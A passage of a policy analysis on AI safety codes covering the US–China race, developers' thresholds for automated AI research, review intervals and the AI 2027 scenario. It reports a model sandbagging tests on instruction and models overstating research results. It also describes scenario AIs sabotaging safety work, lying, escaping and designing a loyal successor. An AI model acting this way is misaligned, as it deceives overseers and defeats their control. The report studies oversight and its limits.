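One reply is that a large lead gives developers time to be cautious. If China is seven months behind, American developers could stop for three months and still be four months ahead. But no single company can use all of that lead. If the best American company is only two months ahead of the next one and pauses alone for three months, it loses first place to an American rival, although the country stays ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without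 some assurance that the others will too. The companies need a common rule to use the national lead for safety, which is the argument for pacing AI development by law or agreement.

The lead would also give a country less time once automated research sped everyone up, so a country that wants to use its lead for safety work has reason to do so before then.

The White House can't rely fully on both the claim that distillation is the main reason for China's progress and the claim that an American slowdown would let China catch up. If distillation is the main reason, as the US official told Reuters, then Chinese developers depend on new American models to copy, and an American slowdown would slow them too. If Chinese engineering matters more, a slowdown would let them catch up.

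Theft raises a similar problem. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American model. Suppose a developer is seven months ahead and can prevent theft with two months of security work. If it does the work, its lead shrinks to five months. If it doesn't, it keeps all seven months unless someone steals the model, which would leave it with no lead. Doing the work gives the longer expected lead if the chance of theft without the work is above two in seven, or about 29 percent. This assumes that the security would succeed, which RAND doubts for attacks by the most capable states, and that the thief has enough computing power to use the stolen model well.

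### What Chinese officials and experts say

Another reply to the White House is that China also fears losing control of AI, as its officials have said repeatedly. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against unrestrained competition between countries and compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. Framework 3.0 states that AI must always remain under human control. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had also drawn attention to loss of control and to AI's biological risks.

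Leading Chinese scientists and Western colleagues have signed joint statements calling for guardrails and coordination. After the presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, scholars at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

But these statements do not prove that China would slow down. CAICT has ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority that needs long-term monitoring, according to AI Safety in China. Beijing may also find it useful to call for restraint while it is behind, since a slower race would help it catch up. The same suspicion applies to American calls for a freeze while the United States is ahead. A better sign of China's intentions would be a decision that put it at a disadvantage, such as a regulator holding back a leading model because of catastrophic risk. No such case is publicly known.

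### Prospects for a code that covers both countries

The US and Chinese governments have made more progress on setting up talks about AI than on agreeing to limits. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in May 2026. At their September summit in Washington, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China's State Council calls it the AI dialogue. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the steps important.

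The channel needs rules before it can do much. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that officials have not publicly said who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert, or what would happen after one. The European code, by contrast, specifies which incidents companies must report and gives them between two and 15 days to do so.

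In Shenzhen that month, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work, and that Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that mistrust over intentions, access and verification could leave the two countries with a communication channel but no continuing process.

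Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would promote when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The G20 is a sensible place to try this because both the United States and China are members. But China has a competing proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Framework 3.0 names as a forum for working out global rules.

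The two countries could probably agree on a short list of duties. The Seoul pledges and the Chinese commitments both already include promises to test models and report on their limits, and each government benefits if the other warns it about an AI system that has escaped control. Both can do these things without giving up any capability.

A shared limit on dangerous models would be much harder to achieve. Each country would have to believe that the other was not secretly training a better model, and their companies already hide their strongest models from each other. The compact's independent checks would therefore matter more than its general principles. But inspectors might also learn trade or military secrets, so Washington and Beijing have more reason to refuse these checks than any other part of the compact.

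## Thresholds for AI that automates AI research

A six-month lead matters much less once AI systems do most AI research, because a rival can then make the same progress in weeks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set capability thresholds meant to detect this change early enough to respond. In November 2026 OpenAI released a model that had crossed the lower of its two thresholds, and Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold, a judgment based on progress it expected.

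### What each company counts as automated research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognize this either by an agent that is better than human research scientists, or by new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months.

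Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

Anthropic has one threshold, which can be met in two ways. The first is that its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration seems likely.

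To illustrate this doubling, Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement overall. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of such progress, or an 81-fold improvement. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

| Threshold | Speed-up that counts | What the company must do |
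|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | None specified | Reduce the risks sufficiently before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fivefold, for several months | Reduce the risks sufficiently during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | "Substantially" above historical rates | Make a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | None specified | The same, with stronger security recommended |
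| Anthropic | Double, observed or expected | Carry out its own list of safety work and publish the findings |

If AI tripled the rate of progress, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, but OpenAI would not have reached Critical by this measure. OpenAI's measure also requires the speed-up to last "several months." If that means three, the company would make the equivalent of 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the measure confirmed that it had reached Critical. The other sign of Critical, a "superhuman research-scientist," could give an earlier warning. However, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework gives no criterion for telling such an agent from current systems, which already outperform people at narrow tasks.

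Google's acceleration level has a similar weakness, since a model reaches it only after speeding up progress. The company tries to compensate by setting alert thresholds slightly below the real ones, and it may test more often if progress speeds up.

### What the companies must do

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified good enough safeguards, which the framework doesn't define in advance. OpenAI said on August 18, 2026, that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, and it released the model 16 days later with new safeguards. A Critical rating for self-improvement might likewise stop a model only briefly.

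Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached either level or uses such a model internally for high-risk work such as automating AI research. It does not require a safety case to continue developing the model. The framework schedules the formal capability assessment before a model's first external release, so a model that Google kept for internal use might start doing research before that assessment was complete.

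*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, calls the April 2026 revision an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. The security rules support this criticism because they let Google judge its protection of a model's weights adequate when it matches what other companies do for similar models, even if all of them are vulnerable.

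Anthropic's own list includes security research and using AI to monitor its development work. But reaching the threshold does not by itself stop training, because the company dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment than any model it has already analyzed.

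### How OpenAI judged its 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, rated none of its three models High for self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra also fell short of High in September. On November 17, just over four months after the July card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below that level.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the five tests behind the September verdict. The most realistic used 41 bugs from OpenAI's research that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In the other tests, the model wrote low-level code for OpenAI's hardware, sped up the training of a small language model, improved existing models in five hours on a single chip, and entered machine learning competitions.

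Astra scored 78.05 percent on the bugs (32 out of 41), below OpenAI's "indicative threshold" for High. With so few bugs, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. OpenAI had also replaced older tests. One was becoming saturated, with models scoring too close to the maximum to be told apart, and another contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions.

A low test score is also weaker evidence than it used to be that a model lacks a dangerous ability. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests without getting caught, the model succeeded. OpenAI has not shown that the model does this unprompted, but a company that relies on tests to rule out such an ability has to consider that a model might.

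Outsiders have done less to check this category than the others. The essay on OpenAI's red line notes that the safety report for GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. The September report's self-improvement section likewise describes only tests that OpenAI ran itself. Outsiders can't easily reproduce a test built from a company's private bugs, but they could run it under supervision.

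In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI with admitting that the model had reached the High threshold instead of avoiding the question. OpenAI increased its monitoring and alignment checks, but he doubts they would be enough when they mattered most. OpenAI said the model was the first it had released externally to reach High, which leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier.

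### How Anthropic judged its models and changed its threshold

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a lower threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic decided on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

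According to the system card for Opus 4.6, the model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, and the decision rested mainly on a staff survey. None of the 16 respondents believed that better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent.

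Staff who use a model every day can notice weaknesses that a test misses. But 16 people is a small sample, they work for the company whose duties depend on their answer, and they disagreed greatly about how much the model helped them. Anthropic recognized the problem and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That was sensible, because the precaution then no longer depended on an uncertain verdict.

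Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. A separate category now covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that might be able to sabotage its work. This category mainly requires published reports describing the risks, the models' behavior and the monitoring.

Anthropic has clarified the remaining threshold twice. In April it specified that the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers, must double. In July it added that AI-driven acceleration doesn't count if progress from other sources slows enough to cancel it out. Suppose those sources slow from a ninefold to a threefold improvement a year, and AI multiplies that by three. The total is still ninefold, so the pace has not doubled as the threshold requires, even though AI accounts for half of the progress.

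Anthropic argues that progress in such a case might continue at a steady rate instead of accelerating. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of an intelligence explosion, which the company admits has been difficult to define. Both clarifications make the threshold harder to cross than it would be under a looser reading of the old text. Zinner reported that Anthropic still told investors four months later that it had met the threshold.

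That declaration revealed a gap in the wording. Anthropic can meet the threshold because of the pace of progress it expects, even if no existing model can replace its researchers. But the outside review rule applies only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic could therefore expect dramatic acceleration before the rule required anyone outside the company to review its reasoning.

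### Better experiments without better inventions

Two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about how close AI is to automating research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to AI models and 24 human experts. The participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so differences in programming skill could not affect the results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, measured by the computing power needed for comparable results.

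The models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend was steady, they had roughly a quarter of the best experts' efficiency in December and overtook them around the beginning of summer. Another year at the same rate would make them about 37 times as efficient as those experts, though eight tasks are a small basis for such a forecast.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

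The studies tested different models, but more importantly, they measured different skills. *TasteVal* measures how efficiently a model makes progress on a task, whereas Epoch AI measured whether a model could match a particular discovery at all. A researcher can be excellent at choosing the next experiment on a defined question and still never think of a new method, and extra efficiency doesn't help much if all the experiments explore the wrong idea.

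Suppose researchers spend half their time choosing and running experiments and half finding new methods. If AI makes the experimental work ten times faster but doesn't help with new methods, a project that used to take 100 days takes 55, a speed-up of about 1.8. That is below even Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. The half without AI help soon limits the overall speed-up, so AI can far surpass experts at part of the job without causing explosive progress.

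The two results fit the companies' verdicts reasonably well. A model that chooses experiments better than experts is at least as useful as the assistant described in OpenAI's High level, while one that recovers 15 percent of a human discovery can't replace a whole research staff. But both studies used released models, and the companies have stronger ones internally.

### Review intervals when research speeds up

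The table converts some fixed intervals into the amount of progress that would fit into them if research ran faster.

| Interval | Research twice as fast | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is testing | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Monthly review | 2 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 60-day wait, the shorter end of Amodei's proposal | 4 months | 10 months | 20 months |
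| Six-month review, the longest gap allowed between Anthropic's risk reports | 1 year | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Yearly review of a framework | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |

If AI progress became ten times faster, the six months between Anthropic's risk reports would contain five years of progress at the old pace, which is longer than the time from ChatGPT's release to December 2026. To keep the amount of progress between reports at today's level, Anthropic would have to publish a full report every 18 days. An outside review that arrived three months after the date it covered, as METR's did, would miss two and a half years of such progress.

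Reviews triggered by events, such as the European code's report on each new flagship model, hold up better. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

A wait before using a new model for research does more than a review of the same length, because it delays the point at which each model can help build the next. Suppose each new generation of models takes four months at the old pace and 12 days at ten times the speed. Without a wait, a company could complete about 30 generations a year. With a 60-day wait after each one, a cycle takes 72 days and the company completes five. Older models would keep working during the wait, so progress would not stop, but testers would have 60 days with each generation instead of 12.

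The example exaggerates how fast the cycle could become, because training also depends on the number of chips available. The wait would have to apply to every leading developer. If one company waited and its equally advanced rival did not, the rival could complete five generations during the 60 days and end up ahead by what used to be 20 months of progress.

### Which safeguards can keep up

AI can speed up safeguards that consist mainly of software. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses in its models and train them to resist. In one of its tests, which hides malicious instructions in web pages and documents, attacks succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released eight weeks later. AI can also read the logs of other AI systems far faster than people can.

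Physical security takes much longer to improve. Google's recommendations for a model that automates research include isolating its weights and better protecting data centers. Suppose a data center security upgrade needs four months of design and eight of construction. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the upgrade still takes 8.4 months. In that time, AI research running at ten times its old speed would make seven years of progress at the old pace.

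Audits fall in between. AI can search the evidence for an auditor, but the auditor then has to decide whether to trust the search. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems might by then do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be capable of manipulating the evidence. The overstated results in Epoch AI's study are a mild example of this problem. Laws are slower still. California's SB 53 took three months to come into force even after the governor signed it. If progress were ten times faster, three months would bring as much of it as two and a half years do now.

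Companies therefore need to start on the slow safeguards well before they reach a threshold, yet they have committed least to these. Anthropic lists security against very capable attackers among its recommendations for the whole industry. Google emphasizes that the whole field must adopt its highest recommended security level, and OpenAI has not defined its safeguards for its Critical threshold.

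### Why internal deployment matters

A model that automates AI research can have its largest effect before release, while it designs its successor inside the company, whereas a model that helps build weapons becomes most dangerous when outsiders can use it. A code that applies only at release could therefore take effect several model generations too late. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable.

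| Code | What it requires for internal use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Safeguards during development at Critical, whether or not the company plans a release |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A safety case before high-risk internal use of a model that has reached a research threshold |
| Anthropic's policy | A published analysis within 30 days of identifying significantly greater risks |
| European code | A decision that the risk is acceptable, but no full report on a model the company never releases |
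| California's SB 53 | A framework that covers internal use, and confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |

Google's rule is the strongest of these for automated research because it requires a safety case before the model is used. Anthropic has 30 days to publish its analysis, starting when it identifies the risk, which may be after the model has started work. If research moves ten times faster, the company could make ten months of progress before publishing.

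OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is an example of stricter internal controls. The company required the model to pass alignment tests and restricted its use for an initial period before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent. It monitored the model's work with systems that could alert people who could stop it. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. But it introduced these controls because of an earlier security incident and Astra's hacking skills, when it rated the model below High for self-improvement.

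The laws give automated research less attention than the voluntary frameworks do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the four subjects that the European code names, which are cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It has no separate tier for self-improvement. To act on automated research under the code, a regulator would probably have to treat it as a source of one of those four risks.

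## Safety codes in intelligence explosion scenarios

Nobody has seen a safety code operate during an intelligence explosion, so forecasters write scenarios that describe in detail, with dates, how such an explosion might unfold. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. In the scenario, a fictional leading company called OpenBrain uses its best models mainly to speed up its own research.

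| Date in the scenario | Newest model | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times normal | 1.3 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | 5.5 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | about 25 |

The last column is a rough calculation. In the scenario, half of normal progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate.

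### Internal use and a stolen model

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that the company's model Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself onto other computers and survive there. The company decides not to release it. Outside the company, only a few dozen US officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do.

Under most of the pledges described so far, this decision would count as caution, but Agent-2 is already tripling the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. Under a policy like Google DeepMind's, the company would need a safety case for that work. Under Anthropic's, it would have reached the research threshold at about this point and would have to publish an analysis, but it would not have to stop. California would receive a confidential summary of the risks within about three months. OpenBrain's managers would decide for themselves whether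 the safety case was adequate and whether the threshold had been reached, and California could enforce little more than the company's own framework.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2's weights in February 2027. The theft takes less than two hours and uses an insider's administrator access to copy about 4 percent of the model from each of 25 servers. OpenBrain, the company that built Agent-2, had prepared for theft by insiders and skilled criminals but not by a state. The European code sets a similar standard, so a company could meet it and still lose its model this way.

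A duty to report the theft would add little, since OpenBrain tells the White House at once. The government then sends military and intelligence staff to improve security, but this takes time, and China already has the model. A code could have helped only by making OpenBrain start improving security a year or more earlier, when the theft was only predicted.

OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it had defined deployment as external release. In May, the British still know nothing about the company's best models, even though OpenBrain has kept to the agreement. A sentence extending the agreement to internal use could have prevented this. A company would probably accept such a sentence more readily before it had a model it wanted to keep secret.

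Current codes would work best at the release of Agent-3-mini in July. OpenBrain gives the model to outside evaluators a week in advance. One of them trains it further on public biological data and finds it alarmingly good at guiding amateurs who want to make a weapon. OpenBrain releases it anyway because users can't get around its safeguards while it runs on the company's servers. The European code would require outside testing, a report to regulators and protection of the model's weights, and the Commission could enforce all three. But by then the more capable Agent-3 has been doing research for four months, and OpenBrain would not have to give regulators a full report on it.

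That same month, OpenBrain's American rivals ask for immediate regulation to slow it down, but they fail because the president already supports the company. Firms that fall behind may thus become the strongest supporters of binding rules, but only once the leader has enough political influence to block those rules.

### The evidence against Agent-4

By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing most of OpenBrain's research. When researchers add random noise to some copies, those copies become better at certain safety tasks, as if the model had been sabotaging them. Tools that monitor the model's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, but these tools raise false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. Company leaders reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

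If-then commitments don't handle the dispute over Agent-4 well, because they depend on what a model *can* do, not what it is trying to do. The outcome of the dispute depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenBrain puts it on the people who are worried, whereas a code that requires a safety case would put it on the company, which would struggle to show that Agent-4 was safe. That advantage is largely lost if the company also judges its own safety case.

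SB 53's duty to report a deceptive model nearly covers OpenBrain's case, but the company could argue that it has only suspicions. Even if it did report, it would have 15 days to do so, and in that time it would make as much algorithmic progress as normally takes about two years. The state could not order it to stop using the model.

Anthropic's competitor clause would not require a delay, because a rival is close behind. OpenAI's clause applies only when a rival has released a dangerous system, which DeepCent has not done, so a company with OpenAI's framework would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It could still add some safety training and monitoring, call this adequate, and continue at almost full speed, as OpenBrain's chief executive proposes.

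In October, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. SB 53 would protect safety staff who took the memo to the authorities, but not to a newspaper. The leak causes a public outcry, and the government joins company leaders on a ten-member Oversight Committee. The story then splits into two endings.

In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and in 2030 AI systems kill almost everyone.

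In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its AI alignment expertise fivefold. They question isolated copies about their past work, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut the model down. According to *AI 2027*, the more transparent replacement speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

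OpenBrain can absorb this loss only because the president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He effectively closes the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. No voluntary code could force these closures and sales. They also give a small group enormous power, and Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend this ending as a plan.

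A code could still have influenced the vote. The endings differ by the votes of two people, who had to decide on evidence the company had gathered about itself. The outside researchers who found the proof arrived only after the committee had chosen to slow down. A rule giving them access in September might have made the safety team's case much stronger.

### The return on software research

Whether progress keeps accelerating in such a scenario depends mainly on r, the return on software research, where software means algorithms, data and everything else that improves AI apart from more computing power. Each time research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. Once AI does the research, better software also adds research effort, so if r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, progress slows because good ideas become harder to find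 faster than AI gets better at finding them.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a formula for this. The time needed for each doubling is the time the last one took, multiplied by

2^(p(1/r − 1)).

The parameter p is lower if additional researchers duplicate one another's work or run short of computing power. The example below assumes that p is 0.5 and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 30 days. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient, which corresponds to about three years of AI progress at the recent rate.

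| r | First doubling | Fifth | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30 days | 76 days | 240 days | 1,050 days |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 300 |
| 1.2 | 30 | 24 | 18 | 235 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 6 | 155 |

Suppose an outside safety review takes 60 days. If r is 0.6, the review at first takes longer than software needs to double, but from the fifth doubling on it takes less, so the code only has to hold up during the early period of rapid progress. If r is 2, the review falls further behind with every doubling. Even at r = 1, the company makes three years of progress in ten months, because research became much faster when AI first took it over. A code could therefore fail even if progress does not keep accelerating.

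Eth and Davidson argued earlier in 2025 that r could plausibly exceed 1, which would allow such an explosion. Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They expect full automation to make software progress between two and 32 times as fast at first, with a median of eight. They see about a 60 percent chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten. They put the chance of an explosion faster than the one in *AI 2027* at roughly 20 percent.

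Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Its weakest input is how far software can improve before it reaches fundamental limits, which they largely have to guess. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AI is doing, make it safe or assess legal risks. A working safety code would impose such pauses, so these forecasts apply to a world in which no code slows development.

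### Whether computing power limits the explosion

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers need chips to run experiments. If a company has a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them will be waiting to run theirs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which the supply of computing power is fixed. In that example, 100 times as much research labor makes progress only six times as fast, and even an unlimited number of researchers can't make it more than about 32 times as fast.

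This cap is very sensitive to how well thinking can replace experiments. Forethought's example sets the number representing this in the formula at −0.2, but at −0.5 the cap would fall from 32 to 4. *Estimating the substitutability between compute and cognitive labor* explains that if extra thinking can't make up for missing experiments, total research input has a ceiling, and r alone doesn't determine whether progress will keep accelerating. The evidence on how well thinking can replace experiments is mixed.

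A related difficulty, according to Epoch AI, is that many efficiency gains may come from a few innovations that help much more in large training runs than in small ones. A company can't find or test these cheaply, even with excellent AI researchers. However, Epoch AI also thinks that some earlier analyses underestimated past software progress, and correcting this makes an explosion more likely. In a July 2026 report listed under Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Trammell argues that millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide, coordinate and combine their work, which could delay an explosion even after AI has automated research.

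*AI 2027* already allows for a large computing bottleneck. Its 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think about 50 times as fast as a person, yet they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold. So the dispute is mostly about how much the bottleneck slows progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree so widely that researchers should test the question directly.

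Besides giving safety codes more time, a computing bottleneck would make them easier to enforce. Inspectors can count chips in data centers, unlike ideas, and check how a company uses them.

### How the forecast has fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimates that measurable progress had reached about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the group's AI 2027 scenario. For example, the scenario predicted that an AI system would score 85 percent on a programming test by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue, though, grew slightly faster than predicted. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, AI would advance from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027.

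The group's forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development as evidence in the group's forecasting model.

The largest change came on November 10, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

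METR's estimate covers one company and ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed. At the lower end, reality would again be well behind the scenario. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people who changed their forecasts in response, but many others who remain skeptical.

The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but in February the group thought the real lead was between zero and two months. This error matters a great deal for voluntary codes because a real developer, unlike OpenBrain, probably could not pause for two months without losing first place to another American company.

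### What has to be ready beforehand

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. Governments would face new weapons, new ways to seize power and new kinds of digital minds in quick succession, while elections, courts and treaties would take as long as they do now. If events moved ten times faster, leaders facing the equivalent of the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have about 31 hours to resolve it.

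MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that advanced AI could help solve many of these problems, so some can wait. Others need attention in advance because they arise before the AI is good enough to help, or because early decisions are hard to reverse. Some agreements are also easier to reach early, before anyone knows who will benefit most. MacAskill and Moorhouse want safeguards against a small group using AI to take power, and early rules on digital minds and on who may claim resources in space. They also want governments to start using AI in their own decisions so that officials can keep up.

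That last argument applies to safety codes. A developer that doesn't know whether it will lead or follow has a reason to accept a duty that binds whoever leads. Once one company has an Agent-2, it knows what it would give up by accepting the duty.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario after *AI 2027*, was published in July 2026 and recommends how to prepare instead of forecasting what will happen. In it, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

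The plan relies on governments being able to locate the chips. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare to each other. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and a secret project running on smuggled chips would be too slow to keep up. If these claims are right, a US–China code is more practical than the difficulty of inspecting AI models suggests. Even so, the group gives something like this plan only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe.

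In September 2025, AI Futures Project called the European code "surprisingly thoughtful." It wrote that Europe had left the world better prepared for very advanced AI, but that only the United States could make it ready.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise of these scenarios in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners had redesigned buildings and retrained workers. Similarly, a more capable model changes little until people build products with it, learn to trust those products and reorganize their work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because customers and regulators demand proof of safety.

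If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, current codes have enough time to work. Legislators can update a law each year, regulators can learn from small accidents, and courts can decide who is liable. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, such as better cyber defenses, so society can cope even if a developer is careless. They favor incident reporting and whistleblower protections but oppose drastic limits on who may build advanced AI, which they think would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

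Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for the spread of AI through hospitals, schools and government offices. It is weaker for the feedback loop in *AI 2027*, in which an AI developer uses its models to do its own research. No outside customer has to trust the product, and the company already has the staff and computers to use it. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence that AI can speed up research inside such a company long before most of the economy has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faster research still won't give AI much power over the world until someone puts it in charge of something important. But that depends on people refusing to give it control, and in *AI 2027* OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity because it is the best hacker available.

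Despite their disagreements, the two groups published a joint article in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which they agreed that transparency, audits and incident reporting are useful, that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. A duty to report on internal models is therefore worth having on either view, but a long mandatory pause is much harder to justify if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

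### What a scenario can show about a code

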